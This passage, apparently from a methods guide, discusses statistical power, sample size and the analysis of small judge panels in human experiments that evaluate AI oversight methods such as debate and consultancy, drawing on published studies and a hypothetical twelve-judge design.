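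Some research on AI evaluation instead supports collecting more answers per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between two AI models using distributions fitted to real sets of human ratings. For many common measures, even five to ten responses per item were too few for reliable tests. When the total number of responses was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item sometimes gave more reproducible results than spreading them across more items.

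The conflict with the formula is smaller than it looks because Homan and colleagues studied subjective ratings, such as how toxic a comment is. For such ratings, the truth about an item is a distribution of opinions, which takes many people to estimate. An oversight experiment with an answer key already has the correct answers. If its outcome is plain accuracy, a judgment on a new question reduces the binomial noise as much as another judgment on an old one, and it also reduces the question term. Repeated judgments still help show which questions mislead people.

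### Questions as a sample

The formula includes variation between questions as a source of error. Researchers who leave it out are assuming, usually without deciding to, that the questions in their experiment are the only ones of interest.

The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised this habit in 1973. Researchers studying memory or reading would show participants a few dozen words, test only whether the result would hold for new participants, and then make a claim about words in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that researchers still seldom allowed for the sampling of their materials. A researcher might use photographs of particular Black and white people to represent the two groups, then analyse the data as though no other photographs were possible. Judd and colleagues showed that ignoring the variation between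 such items can seriously bias the results.

The questions in an oversight experiment should be treated as a sample because they are rarely of interest in themselves. They stand in for the much larger set of problems on which people will someday have to supervise AI systems. Wells and Windschitl (1999) state that an experiment needs several instances of a category whenever the instances might differ from one another. Debates about different stories clearly might differ. A method could do well on one set of questions because the decisive quotations happen to be short and easy to find, and a significance test that accounts only for variation among judges would not reveal this.

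However, some claims concern only the items tested. Suppose a laboratory has 60 safety-critical answers from a model and wants to know whether its reviewers check them more accurately after a debate. The claim covers only those 60 answers, so the analysis should omit the question term. According to Wolsiefer and colleagues, the result then extends to new participants, but only if they see exactly the same materials. The same argument applies to judges, since a laboratory with twelve permanent reviewers may want to know only about those twelve.

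Each claim has its own standard error, which comes from dropping the terms it does not need:

| Claim about the gain from debate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| For these 12 judges on these 60 questions | 3.9 |
| For these judges on new questions of the same kind | 4.4 |
| For new judges of the same kind on these questions | 4.6 |
| For new judges on new questions | 4.95 |

Both sides of the argument are partly right, and which standard error to use depends on what the conclusion claims. A paper that concludes that "debate helps people judge AI" but reports the 3.9-point standard error has used the first row for a claim that needs the last. Published conclusions in this field are nearly always about people and questions in general, so the last row is the sensible default.

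The choice matters most when there are few materials. Liu and colleagues used only four stories, yet the interval around their estimate for manipulative rhetoric implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. If the true effect varied between stories with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error with four stories would be at least 4 points. Their narrow interval therefore makes sense only if the effect hardly varies between stories or if the claim is limited to these four.

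A selected set of questions is still not a random one after the question term is added. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly and that fewer than half of the readers limited to 45 seconds answered correctly. They also required the readers to agree that each question was unambiguous. Their results can extend at most to other questions that would pass the same filter. Judd and colleagues note that a more uniform set of people or items gives a more precise estimate, but one that applies to a narrower range of people or items.

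### The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment

Khan and colleagues' experiment is a good place to apply the formula because its layout is close to the twelve-judge study's. They recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits spent a week answering 24 easier questions with feedback, then a week on 24 hard ones without it.

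Khan and colleagues then cut the pool from 30 judges to 21 by removing everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other workers, along with anyone whose written explanations were poor. They avoided selecting on accuracy because a real supervisor of a superhuman system would have no answer key, but they later found that agreement and accuracy ranked the workers very similarly. The remaining 21 were therefore more accurate than the original 30 would have been, and probably more alike. This makes the comparison between methods more precise, but the results apply to selected and well-practised judges.

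The judges practiced on seven batches of questions in five weeks while the researchers adjusted the prompts and models. The final test gave each judge 47 new questions and produced 953 judgments. Each judge answered about a quarter of the questions in each of four conditions: debate and consultancy, each in a static version (a finished transcript) and an interactive one. Khan and colleagues varied which questions each judge saw in which condition, so differences in judges' general skill and in question difficulty largely cancel when the conditions are compared, as in the twelve-judge study.

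They also generated a fresh transcript for every judgment, even when two judges had the same question in the same condition. If several judges had read one transcript, an unlucky choice of quotation would have misled them all, and the question term would have grown. The pooled votes suggest that judges' errors on a question were far from identical. Combining up to six judgments, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy under debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If all the judges had got the same questions wrong, pooling would have barely raised accuracy.

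Accuracy was 88% under debate and 78% under consultancy. The consultancy figure averages accuracy with honest consultants and accuracy with dishonest ones, which corrects for any imbalance in how often each appeared. The difference was significant in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048).

The main chart's caption labels its error bars as 95% confidence intervals, while the chart of the earlier batches uses the standard error of the mean. Neither caption explains how the bars were calculated or mentions an allowance for repeated judges and questions, though readers could check the public code. The appendix shows how accuracy varied between judges and between questions, and judges differed less under debate than under consultancy. But its charts show the spread under each method separately, and the formula requires the spread of the gains. A good deal of the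 spread is also chance, since each judge saw only about 23 debates and, with that few, even equally able judges would show a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points.

Without better figures, the assumptions from the twelve-judge study allow a rough estimate of how much variation across judges and questions could matter. Combining the static and interactive versions gives about 480 judgments per method, and binomial noise alone gives the 10-point difference a standard error of 2.4 points. If the gain also varies with a standard deviation of 8 points across the 21 judges and 15 points across the 47 questions, the standard error rises to 3.7 points. The 95% interval is then about 3 to 17 points, so the overall advantage of debate is still clear.

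The separate results are less secure, with only about 240 judgments per method. If the reported p-values came from tests that treat judgments as independent, the same allowance would raise the static result's p-value from 0.001 to about 0.01 and the interactive result's from 0.048 to about 0.13, which is no longer significant. These figures depend on the assumed spreads. Smaller spreads would raise the p-values less, but even a small one could push 0.048 above 0.05.

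The other headline comparison, between 88% with debate and 60% for judges who saw only the question and the answers, has a different weakness. Because people remember questions they have already seen, Khan and colleagues measured the 60% in a later experiment on 24 other questions, so differences in question difficulty don't cancel out. If difficulty had a standard deviation of 20 points, using different questions would add a standard error of about 5 points, which is large but not nearly enough to explain the 28-point gap.

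The earlier batches offer some reassurance, which no formula can, that the result holds for new questions. Each batch used new stories, and debate beat consultancy in every batch that included both, even as the prompts and models changed. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%. However, the judges were the same 21 people throughout, so the 2,362 judgments from those batches add evidence about new questions without adding any new judges.

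## Calculating how many judges and questions are needed

To choose a sample size, researchers start with the smallest difference they want to detect, calculate how small the standard error must be to detect it reliably, and then look for a number of judges and questions that would make it that small.

### The formula for independent judgments

To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates also scatter around the true difference, and 80% of them land above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If all judgments are independent and the two methods have true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of judgments required per method is

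n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For accuracies of 70% and 80%, this gives

n = 2.80² × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.10² ≈ 291.

For 90% power, the multiplier rises from 2.80 to 3.24 and n to 389. Small differences are expensive, and differences near 50% accuracy cost more than equally large ones near 100%:

| True accuracies | Judgments per method for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 70% and 75% | 1,248 |
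| 70% and 80% | 291 |
| 70% and 85% | 118 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 85% and 95% | 138 |

If the sample size is fixed, multiplying the standard error by 2.80 gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the design would detect with 80% power. Carro and colleagues, who planned their study around a different test, had about 90 people in each condition with a single judge. Near 50% accuracy, the difference between two such conditions has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 21 points. A comparison of this size would miss a real 10-point difference almost three times in four.

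### What the twelve-judge study can detect

The twelve-judge study has 240 judgments per method, a little short of 291. If the judgments were independent, the study would have about 72% power to detect an improvement from 70% to 80%.

A stricter significance threshold would lower the power. If the researchers gave all three contrasts equal weight, they could use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by three and so requires p below about 0.017. Clustering also lowers power by raising the standard error from 3.9 to 4.95 points.

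| Judgments | Threshold | Power to detect 10 points | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 72% | 11 points |
| Independent | Bonferroni for three contrasts | 56% | 13 points |
| With judge and question variation | 5% | 52% | 14 points |
| With judge and question variation | Bonferroni for three contrasts | 35% | 16 points |

The researchers chose a single main contrast in advance, so the starting estimate of power is the 52% in the third row. Twelve people give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary, so a sound test requires an observed gain of about 2.2 standard errors instead of 1.96, which reduces power to about 46%. But the variance formula slightly overstates the standard error, and correcting it to 4.7 points raises power to about 51%. The study therefore has roughly an even chance of detecting the 10-point gain that would persuade the researchers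 to adopt debate. If they find no significant difference, they will have learned very little about whether the gain exists.

### Trading judges against questions

Standard sample-size calculators treat participants as the only sample. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, work through a method by Westfall, Judd and Kenny for experiments that sample both people and items. The method combines the sources of variance into one standard error and accounts for how well the data can estimate each source. If the number of questions is fixed, adding judges raises power only up to a ceiling, which may be well below 100%.

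The table applies this approach to the twelve-judge study, using the stricter test and the larger standard error. Each row is a design with 80% power to detect a 10-point gain, assuming three methods and that every judge answers every question once.

| Judges | Questions | Debates per judge | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 210 | 70 | 2,520 |
| 18 | 105 | 35 | 1,890 |
| 24 | 75 | 25 | 1,800 |
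| 30 | 60 | 20 | 1,800 |
| 60 | 39 | 13 | 2,340 |
| 99 | 30 | 10 | 2,970 |

The designs that need the fewest judgments have 24 to 30 judges and require 1,800 judgments, two and a half times as many as the twelve-judge study collects. Keeping the same twelve judges is possible, but 70 debates at fifteen minutes each would take every judge more than 17 hours, not counting the other two methods. With fewer than about 7 judges or 20 questions, power can't reach 80%, however large the other number is.

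These figures depend on the assumption that gains have a standard deviation of 8 points between judges and 15 points between questions. If the standard deviation between judges were 4 points, the original design would have 53% power instead of 46%. If it were 15 points, power would be 32%. Since nobody knows the right value, it makes sense to repeat the calculation for several plausible ones and plan for one of the less favourable.

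### Simulating the experiment

A formula covers only the designs and tests for which somebody has derived it. Simulation is more flexible, because the researchers write a program that runs the planned experiment on invented data, where they know the true effect. For the twelve-judge study, the steps are:

1. Draw twelve judges, giving each a random level of skill and a random deviation from the average gain under debate.
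2. Draw sixty questions, giving each a random level of ease and its own deviation from the average gain.
3. Follow the rotation to decide which judge sees which question under which method, calculate the probability of a correct answer in each case, and generate a right or wrong answer at random.
4. Fit the planned statistical model to the 720 judgments, and record the estimated gain and its p-value.
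5. Repeat the first four steps at least 1,000 times, with new judges and new questions each time.
6. Count how often the result is significant and in the right direction. That share is the estimated power.

In the third step, adding percentages doesn't work well because, with the assumed spreads and standard deviations of 10 points for skill and 15 for difficulty, about a fifth of the debate judgments would have a probability above 100%. Programs avoid this by adding on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where 70% is 0.85 and 80% is 1.39. For example, a judge might have a skill of +0.5 and gain less than average from debate (−0.4), and the question might be hard (−0.8) but one on which debate helps slightly more than average (+0.3). With the model's answer alone, the log-odds are 0.85 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.55, a probability of about 63%. Under debate they are 0.55 + 0.54 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.99, or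 about 73%. Averaging over varied judges and questions pulls accuracy towards 50%, so the researchers also need to raise the starting values until the simulated averages are 70% and 80%.

Running more simulated experiments makes the power estimate more precise. If the true power is 50%, 1,000 simulated experiments give an estimate within about 3 percentage points of it 95% of the time, while 200 give one within about 7. Running the program with an average gain of zero, while still letting individual gains vary, tests whether the planned model produces too many false positives. It should find a significant effect in about 5% of runs. If it finds one in 12%, the model leaves out variation that it should include, and its apparent power comes partly from a high false positive rate.

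Simulations can give larger estimates of the required sample size than formulas do. Brysbaert and Stevens used data from a published experiment in which 1,020 people responded to 420 words, and related cues sped up responses by about 16 milliseconds. By the formula, 40 people and about 96 words would have given adequate power. But when Brysbaert and Stevens repeatedly sampled 40 people and 40 words from the real data and ran simulations based on those samples, average power was only 41%, and they concluded that the formula's estimates were too optimistic. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments of this kind. That number shouldn't be applied to oversight experiments, because the 16-millisecond effect was less than a tenth of the standard deviation of a single response, whereas a 10-point gain in accuracy is nearly a quarter of the corresponding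 standard deviation.

### Human evaluations in language research

Research on language models had a similar problem with small samples before the current oversight experiments began. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined 117 comparisons in which people rated a new system and the best existing one, taken from 41 papers at a leading language-processing conference in 2019. Of these experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer and 57% collected three ratings per item. A third did not report how many ratings each item received, so readers could not check their power.

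Card and colleagues estimated the variation between raters and between items from several large datasets, then simulated experiments much as described above to find out what such designs could detect. With typical variation, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

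Three ratings for each of 100 items make 300 ratings, close to the 291 judgments in the first calculation. Ratings on a scale aren't directly comparable with right-or-wrong judgments, but the result shows that a simple count can be badly misleading when a few raters supply all the data. Although the survey describes one conference in 2019 rather than current practice, its advice to run a power analysis before collecting human ratings and share the anonymised raw data afterwards would still help the next oversight team, which needs realistic values for how much judges and questions vary.

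Software has made the basic calculation easy. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a free Python library that calculates power with the two-proportion formula or by simulation, and can resample whole clusters when it calculates confidence intervals. The library is designed to compare AI models on the same test items, and its standard data table has columns for item and model but not for a human judge. Its simulation can make two models' answers depend on shared item difficulty, a setting Chandrahas describes as indicative only. The library is useful for checking the figure of 291, but it doesn't include variation in how much individual judges gain. To include that variation, researchers need a simulation or the method of Westfall and colleagues, which has a free web calculator. The R package simr, which Brysbaert and Stevens used, can simulate new data from a fitted model with both judges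 and questions.

### Why significant estimates are too large

When power is low, significant results also exaggerate the true effect, as in the pilot example. In the twelve-judge study, an estimated gain must be at least 9.7 points to be significant, even by the lenient threshold of 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain is 5 points, every significant result in favour of debate will be at least 1.9 times the true gain. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) recommends calculating two things before running a study: this exaggeration (Type M error, for magnitude) and the probability that a significant result points in the wrong direction (Type S error, for sign).

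The table shows what would happen over many repetitions of the twelve-judge study, with a standard error of 4.95 points and the 1.96 threshold.

| True gain | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 12 points | 5.9 times | 13% |
| 5 points | 17% | 12 points | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 10 points | 52% | 14 points | 1.4 times | Almost none |
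| 15 points | 86% | 16 points | 1.1 times | Almost none |

The exaggeration depends only on power. Significant results overstate the true effect by an average factor of about 1.4 in any study with 50% power, and about 2.5 in any study with 17% power. The third column shows that significant estimates average about 12 points when the true gain is 2 or 5, and about 14 when it is 10. A published gain of 13 points from a study like this is therefore weak evidence about whether debate is barely useful or well worth adopting.

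Dividing the estimate by 1.4 would not reliably correct it, because the right factor depends on the true gain, which the study was trying to measure. Lakens (2025) points out in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* that although Gelman and Carlin recommend these calculations both before and after data collection, Gelman has since said that he would not use them in practice and sees their value as mainly rhetorical. That is a fair criticism of using them as a routine statistic, but they are still useful for planning because they show that a small study can get an effect's size or direction wrong, as well as fail to detect it.

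The exaggeration comes entirely from selecting significant results. The estimates from the twelve-judge study would be correct on average across all repetitions, significant or not. A team that commits to publishing its result whatever the p-value adds an unbiased but imprecise estimate to the literature.

### What to do when recruitment is capped

Many teams can't recruit 24 suitable judges or can't pay for 1,800 judgments. The cheapest way to increase power may be to run fewer conditions. If the researchers dropped consultancy and each judge answered 30 questions under each remaining method, the same 720 judgments would give 360 per method. Power for the main contrast would rise from 46% to about 56%, but the researchers would lose the comparison with earlier debate studies.

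The twelve-judge study already has every judge work under every method. Splitting the judges into separate groups of six would reduce its power to about 26%. But when judges use every method, experience with one may affect their performance under another. A judge who has watched debaters expose misleading quotations may become more suspicious of the model's unsupported answers, which would make debate look less useful than it is. Random ordering spreads such effects over the experiment but doesn't remove them.

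With a limit of 720 judgments, using more judges with fewer questions each would also increase power. Power would be about 54% if 24 judges each answered 30 of the 60 questions, and about 57% if 48 judges each answered 15. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a 2018 paper on the design of psychological experiments, concludes more generally that adding people increases power more than adding trials. In oversight experiments, though, each new judge may need extensive preparation, such as the two weeks of practice that Khan and colleagues' recruits completed. Reducing the preparation would let researchers use more judges, but the results would then apply to less experienced judges.

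A pre-test can help by showing which judges were better to begin with. If true skill has a standard deviation of 10 points and average accuracy is about 75%, a 20-question test could account for about half of the variation in skill. This is valuable when different people use each method. In the twelve-judge study it would add almost nothing, because general skill already cancels out. To help there, a pre-test would have to predict who gains most from debate.

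Evidence from machine translation also suggests expecting only modest gains from side information. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, calculated how much an automatic quality score could improve estimates based on human ratings. In two of their three datasets, even a perfect score would have helped only as much as collecting 1.2 to 1.3 times as many ratings. In the third, where raters were much more consistent, it would have helped as much as collecting 4.3 times as many. Researchers would have needed at least twice as many ratings for half of the past comparisons studied to reach significance reliably.

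Wei and colleagues had more success with planned interim looks. Their procedure tests the data at three points fixed in advance and stops early if p falls below 0.0221, a threshold chosen to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. In simulations on 4,004 comparisons between translation systems, it achieved the same power as a fixed 1,200 ratings per comparison with an average of 990, about 18% fewer. A single study might still have to continue to the end, however. To keep 80% power with this threshold, its maximum sample would have to be about 17% larger than a fixed sample, or 340 independent judgments per method in the earlier example instead of 291.

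Wei and colleagues also tested a version that abandons a comparison if p is above 0.5 at an interim look. A team comparing hundreds of translation systems can give up on small differences and spend the money on more promising comparisons, but the rule is riskier for a team with only one oversight experiment. If debate really added 10 points, the rule would have about a one in four chance of stopping the twelve-judge study after a third of the data.

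Several teams could instead run the same protocol and pool their results. Two copies of the twelve-judge study, with different judges and questions, would together have nearly 80% power, and three would have about 93%. These figures assume that the average gain is the same for every team. If differences in recruitment or training made the gain vary between teams with a standard deviation of 5 points, an estimate of the general gain from two teams would have a standard error of about 5 points, no better than originally calculated for one team. Teams also need to agree in advance on the protocol and on publishing every result, because pooling only the published successes would overstate the gain.

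### Adding AI judges to human ratings

Researchers can afford to have AI judges read thousands of debates. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes using them to supplement people instead of replacing them. An AI judge rates every item, and people rate a random subset. Researchers then use the AI ratings to predict the missing human ones, and correct the predictions using the items that have both ratings. Because the subset is random, the estimate of the average human rating remains valid even if the AI judge is systematically wrong.

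The saving depends on R², the share of variation in human ratings that the AI ratings can predict. Suppose a study would need n* human ratings without AI help. With N items rated by AI, Kim's formula implies that the number of human ratings required is

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

In one of Kim's examples, n* is 200, R² is 0.7 and the AI judge rates 2,000 items, so 65 human ratings are enough. Adding more AI ratings has diminishing returns, and the number of human ratings needed, n, can never fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

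An R² of 0.7 is probably far too optimistic for right-or-wrong judgments. If a person and an AI judge are each right 75% of the time and choose the same answer in 80% of cases, R² is only about 0.22. The 291 human judgments needed per method would then fall to 243 with 1,000 AI judgments, and no number of AI judgments would bring the total below 228. Researchers must also estimate R² from a pilot, and if the pilot overstates it, the main study will be too small. Kim suggests collecting more human ratings on the types of items where the AI judge predicts people poorly. This reduces the human ratings needed by up to 13% when R² differs greatly between types, but by only about 2% when the difference is moderate.

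The method has further limits in an oversight experiment. Kim's formula treats ratings as independent. Extra AI ratings can't show how a new group of people would respond to debate, so the experiment is still limited by having only twelve human judges. Some of the agreement between people and AI judges arises because both find the same questions hard, and the rotation already cancels out differences in question difficulty. The AI judge also needs the same material as the person, which is simple to provide with finished transcripts, but in an interactive debate the judge's questions change what the debaters write.

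Using AI judges instead of people makes it possible to collect enough judgments, but the experiment then no longer tests whether an oversight method works for human judges. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues used AI judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each, which took about five million language model calls. They suggest studies with human judges for comparison. Carro and colleagues tested both human and AI judges and found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models, so even a very precise result from AI judges may not apply to people.

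## Analysing judgments from a small panel

With 5 to 30 judges, the choice of method for computing an interval and a p-value can by itself determine whether a result is significant. For example, Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, reanalysed TRIGGER, a trial of two blood transfusion policies with 936 patients at six centres, three per policy. All six analyses estimated 0.7 fewer units of blood per patient under the stricter policy, but the p-values ranged from below 0.001, when the analysis ignored the centres, to 0.15.

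The twelve-judge study can show the same thing. Suppose the judges get these numbers of questions right, out of 20 under each method:

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 17 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 15 | 18 | 13 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Model's answer alone | 14 | 17 | 11 | 16 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
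| Difference | 3 | −2 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 | −4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Accuracy is 80% under debate (192 of 240) and 70% with the model's answer alone (168 of 240). The estimated gain is 10 points whichever analysis the researchers use, but the uncertainty around it is not the same:

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled test of two proportions | 3.9 | 2 to 18 | 0.011 |
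| Cluster-robust, uncorrected | 4.4 | 1 to 19 | 0.023 |
| Resampling whole judges | 4.4 | 1 to 19 | About 0.02 |
| t-test on per-judge differences | 4.6 | −0.1 to 20.1 | 0.053 |
| Sign-flip test on the same differences | None | None | 0.066 |
| Judges and questions combined | 5.0 | −1 to 21 | 0.07 |

The pooled test treats all 480 judgments as independent. Researchers can't tell from its output when they aren't, because the test doesn't account for who made each judgment. It is suitable for experiments in which each person makes one judgment and people judge mostly different material, but it isn't suitable for this experiment.

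### Comparing each judge with themselves

The simplest remedy is to reduce each judge's results to one number, the difference in the bottom row of the first table, and analyse the twelve differences. Their mean is 2 answers and their standard deviation is 3.19, so the standard error is 3.19/√12 = 0.92 answers, or 4.6 percentage points. Dividing the mean by the standard error gives t = 2.17.

The t-distribution accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only twelve judges. It sets the cutoff at 2.2 standard errors, the value used in the power calculation. With five judges, the cutoff rises to 2.78.

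The t-test assumes that the judges are independent of each other and that their differences are roughly normally distributed. The second assumption is fairly forgiving. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, simulated trials with 8 to 30 clusters and yes-or-no outcomes. A t-test on one summary per cluster, with every cluster weighted equally, had an inflated false-positive rate in only 1% of their scenarios, and skewed cluster effects made no difference. Weighting clusters by the information they seemed to carry made matters worse, because the weights were themselves estimates. (In these trials each cluster received only one treatment, as if half of the judges had used debate and half had not.)

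With few judges, the t-test has low power and gives a wide confidence interval. One unusual person can also change the result. Leaving out judge 8, who did worse under debate, lowers p to 0.011, while leaving out judge 3, who gained most, raises it to 0.11. Repeating the test with each judge left out in turn takes a minute and shows how much the conclusion depends on any one person.

The rotation makes the test slightly too conservative. Judges 1–4 had debates on one set of questions and the model's answer alone on another, so if one set is harder, all four of their differences shift in the same direction. These shifts cancel in the average over all twelve judges but still add to the spread that the t-test measures.

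A more serious limitation is that the test covers new judges but not new questions. Researchers can fix this by also calculating one difference per question, from its four debate judgments and its four judgments with the model's answer alone. Suppose the 60 differences give a standard error of 4.4 points. Chance variation in individual answers is part of both standard errors, so the researchers add the two variances and subtract the variance for independent judgments once:

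SE² = 4.6² + 4.4² − 3.9² ≈ 5.0².

Economists call this two-way clustering. By chance, the formula can give a standard error smaller than either of the first two, in which case the larger of those two is safer. The last row of the results table uses a standard error of 5.0 and the t-distribution for twelve judges.

### Randomisation tests

A randomisation test needs no assumption about normality. If debate makes no difference, judge 3 was as likely to score 7 answers lower under debate as 7 answers higher. The researcher therefore tries all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of plus and minus signs on the twelve differences and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. Here 272 do, so p = 272/4,096 ≈ 0.066. The Python library that Chandrahas describes checks every combination when there are twelve or fewer units, so it can run this test exactly if the researcher enters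 judges in place of test items.

A permutation test on a small panel has few possible shuffles, which limits how small the p-value can be. With J judges, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᴶ, which is 0.0005 for twelve judges, 0.031 for six and 0.0625 for five. A five-judge panel therefore can't reach significance at the 0.05 level, even if all five judges do far better under debate. The test must also shuffle the same units that the experimenters assigned to methods. If they assigned methods to whole groups of judges or to whole stories, shuffling individual judgments would give a p-value that is much too small.

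### Corrected standard errors and resampling

Cluster-robust standard errors keep every judgment in the analysis. The researcher fits an ordinary regression, adds up the prediction errors for each judge, and bases the standard error on how much those totals vary between judges. Generalised estimating equations are a common version for yes-or-no outcomes.

The method gives standard errors that are too small when there are few clusters. In simulations by Kahan and colleagues, generalised estimating equations with six clusters and no correction produced false positives 18.5% of the time instead of 5%. With 70 clusters, the rate was still about 6%. A small-sample correction brought the false positive rate close to 5% even with six clusters. For data as balanced as the twelve-judge study's, the usual correction raises the standard error from 4.4 to 4.6 and uses the t-distribution. This gives the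 same result as a t-test on per-judge differences.

With uneven data, the corrected method offers more than the t-test, but it can fail to reach a solution. Thompson and colleagues found that a version that modelled the correlation within clusters failed in this way in about a third of cases when cluster sizes varied widely around an average of 50. Researchers also often skip the correction. Kahan and colleagues reviewed 100 medical trials published in 2011 and found that none of those using generalised estimating equations or mixed models reported a correction for small samples.

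Resampling whole judges, a form of bootstrap, has a similar fault. The computer draws twelve judges at random from the original twelve, allowing repeats, recalculates the gain, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Keeping all of a judge's answers together is right, but the resampled gains vary slightly too little, and the interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from twelve people. The interval is therefore noticeably narrower than the one from the t-test. If judges' gains are roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 91% of the time with twelve judges and about 85% with five.

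The wild cluster bootstrap is a refinement that randomly flips the signs of each cluster's prediction errors. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) applied it to a comparison with 22 clusters of tasks, and the p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018. The result was still significant, but the same ninefold increase would turn 0.01 into 0.09. The method doesn't solve the problem of very small panels either. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of the theory, warns that when the number of clusters is small and fixed, the method seems to need rather restrictive assumptions about how similar the clusters are.

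### Mixed models

A logistic mixed model describes judges and questions together. For judge j and question q, it sets

log-odds of a correct judgment = a + bD + uⱼ + v_q + (gⱼ + h_q)D,

where D is 1 under debate and 0 with the model's answer alone. The average effect of debate is b. The terms uⱼ and v_q are the judge's general skill and the question's ease, and gⱼ and h_q are how much more or less than average debate helps that judge and on that question. The model assumes that all four vary normally around zero, and it estimates how widely.

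The terms that matter for the contrast are gⱼ and h_q. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* makes a similar distinction for medical trials in which each clinic uses both treatments. Patients of the same clinic resemble each other, and more so if they were treated in the same period. Similarly, two debate judgments by one person are more alike than a debate judgment and a judgment without debate by that person.

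Four spreads are hard to estimate from twelve people and sixty questions. If judges' true gains had a standard deviation of 8 points, between a quarter and a third of twelve-judge studies would estimate it as exactly zero, because the observed gains would vary no more than chance alone predicts. The fitted model would then have the same gain for every judge and would understate the standard error, at about 4.4 points instead of 4.95. A 10-point gain in such a study would have p ≈ 0.02.

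Software often gives some warning, such as a "singular fit", a standard deviation of zero, a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 between skill and gain, or a failure to converge. Deleting gⱼ and h_q until the warnings stop imposes the false assumption that everyone gains equally.

The fitting method matters too. Thompson and colleagues found that adaptive quadrature, a common way of fitting these models, gave standard errors averaging 12% too small with eight very large clusters. An alternative, restricted pseudo-likelihood, controlled the false positive rate but could be far too conservative, with a false positive rate of only 0.8% for eight clusters of about ten observations each. With either method, up to 10% of models failed to converge when clusters were few and small and the outcome was rare.

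Kahan and colleagues found a milder problem for numerical outcomes. Without a correction, mixed models with six clusters had a false positive rate of about 8.5%. In the TRIGGER data, the correction raised the mixed model's p-value from 0.01 to 0.04.

### Bayesian multilevel models

A Bayesian multilevel model can use the same equation but adds a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes the values the researchers consider plausible before seeing the data. If the prior for the spread of judges' gains is centred on several points, with a tail towards larger values, the estimated spread does not collapse to zero. The model also averages over possible spreads instead of picking one. It therefore suits small panels, as long as readers accept the prior.

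With few judges, though, the data can do little to correct for a poor prior. Suppose the researchers use a normal prior for the average gain, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, and for simplicity treat the standard error of 5.0 as known. Debate then has a 96% probability of helping at all, but only a 33% probability of adding at least 10 points, the gain they need before adopting it. Widening the prior's standard deviation to 20 points barely changes the first probability (97%) but raises the second to 45%.

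Analysts can detect this problem by refitting the model with two or three defensible priors and checking whether the answer changes. With only four or five clusters, a very vague prior for the spread can also produce implausibly wide intervals. The fitting software gives its own warnings, for example when repeated runs converge on different answers.

### A default for the twelve-judge study

The researchers choose the average of the per-judge differences as their main analysis. They calculate its interval using the standard error that combines judges and questions and the t-distribution for twelve judges. This method applies to the new judges and new questions they want to make a claim about, it can't fail to converge, and anyone can check it in a spreadsheet. The interval, from −1 to 21 points, is consistent with both no gain and a gain twice as large as they need.

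Their cross-check is the logistic mixed model with gⱼ and h_q included, which uses every judgment and goes wrong in different ways from the t-test. The sign-flip test would be a weaker check because it uses the same twelve numbers as the t-test and usually agrees with it. If the mixed model gives a much smaller p-value than the t-test, the researchers first check whether it has estimated one of the spreads as zero. The plan names the main analysis in advance, so they can't pick the better result when the two analyses disagree.

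TRIGGER's published analysis plan, *Update on the transfusion in gastrointestinal bleeding (TRIGGER) trial*, similarly specified one summary per centre with equal weights, because methods based on individual patients may perform poorly with few clusters. That analysis gave p = 0.12. Even the three methods that Kahan and colleagues consider appropriate gave p-values from 0.04 to 0.15, so researchers who use only appropriate methods could still pick one for its result.

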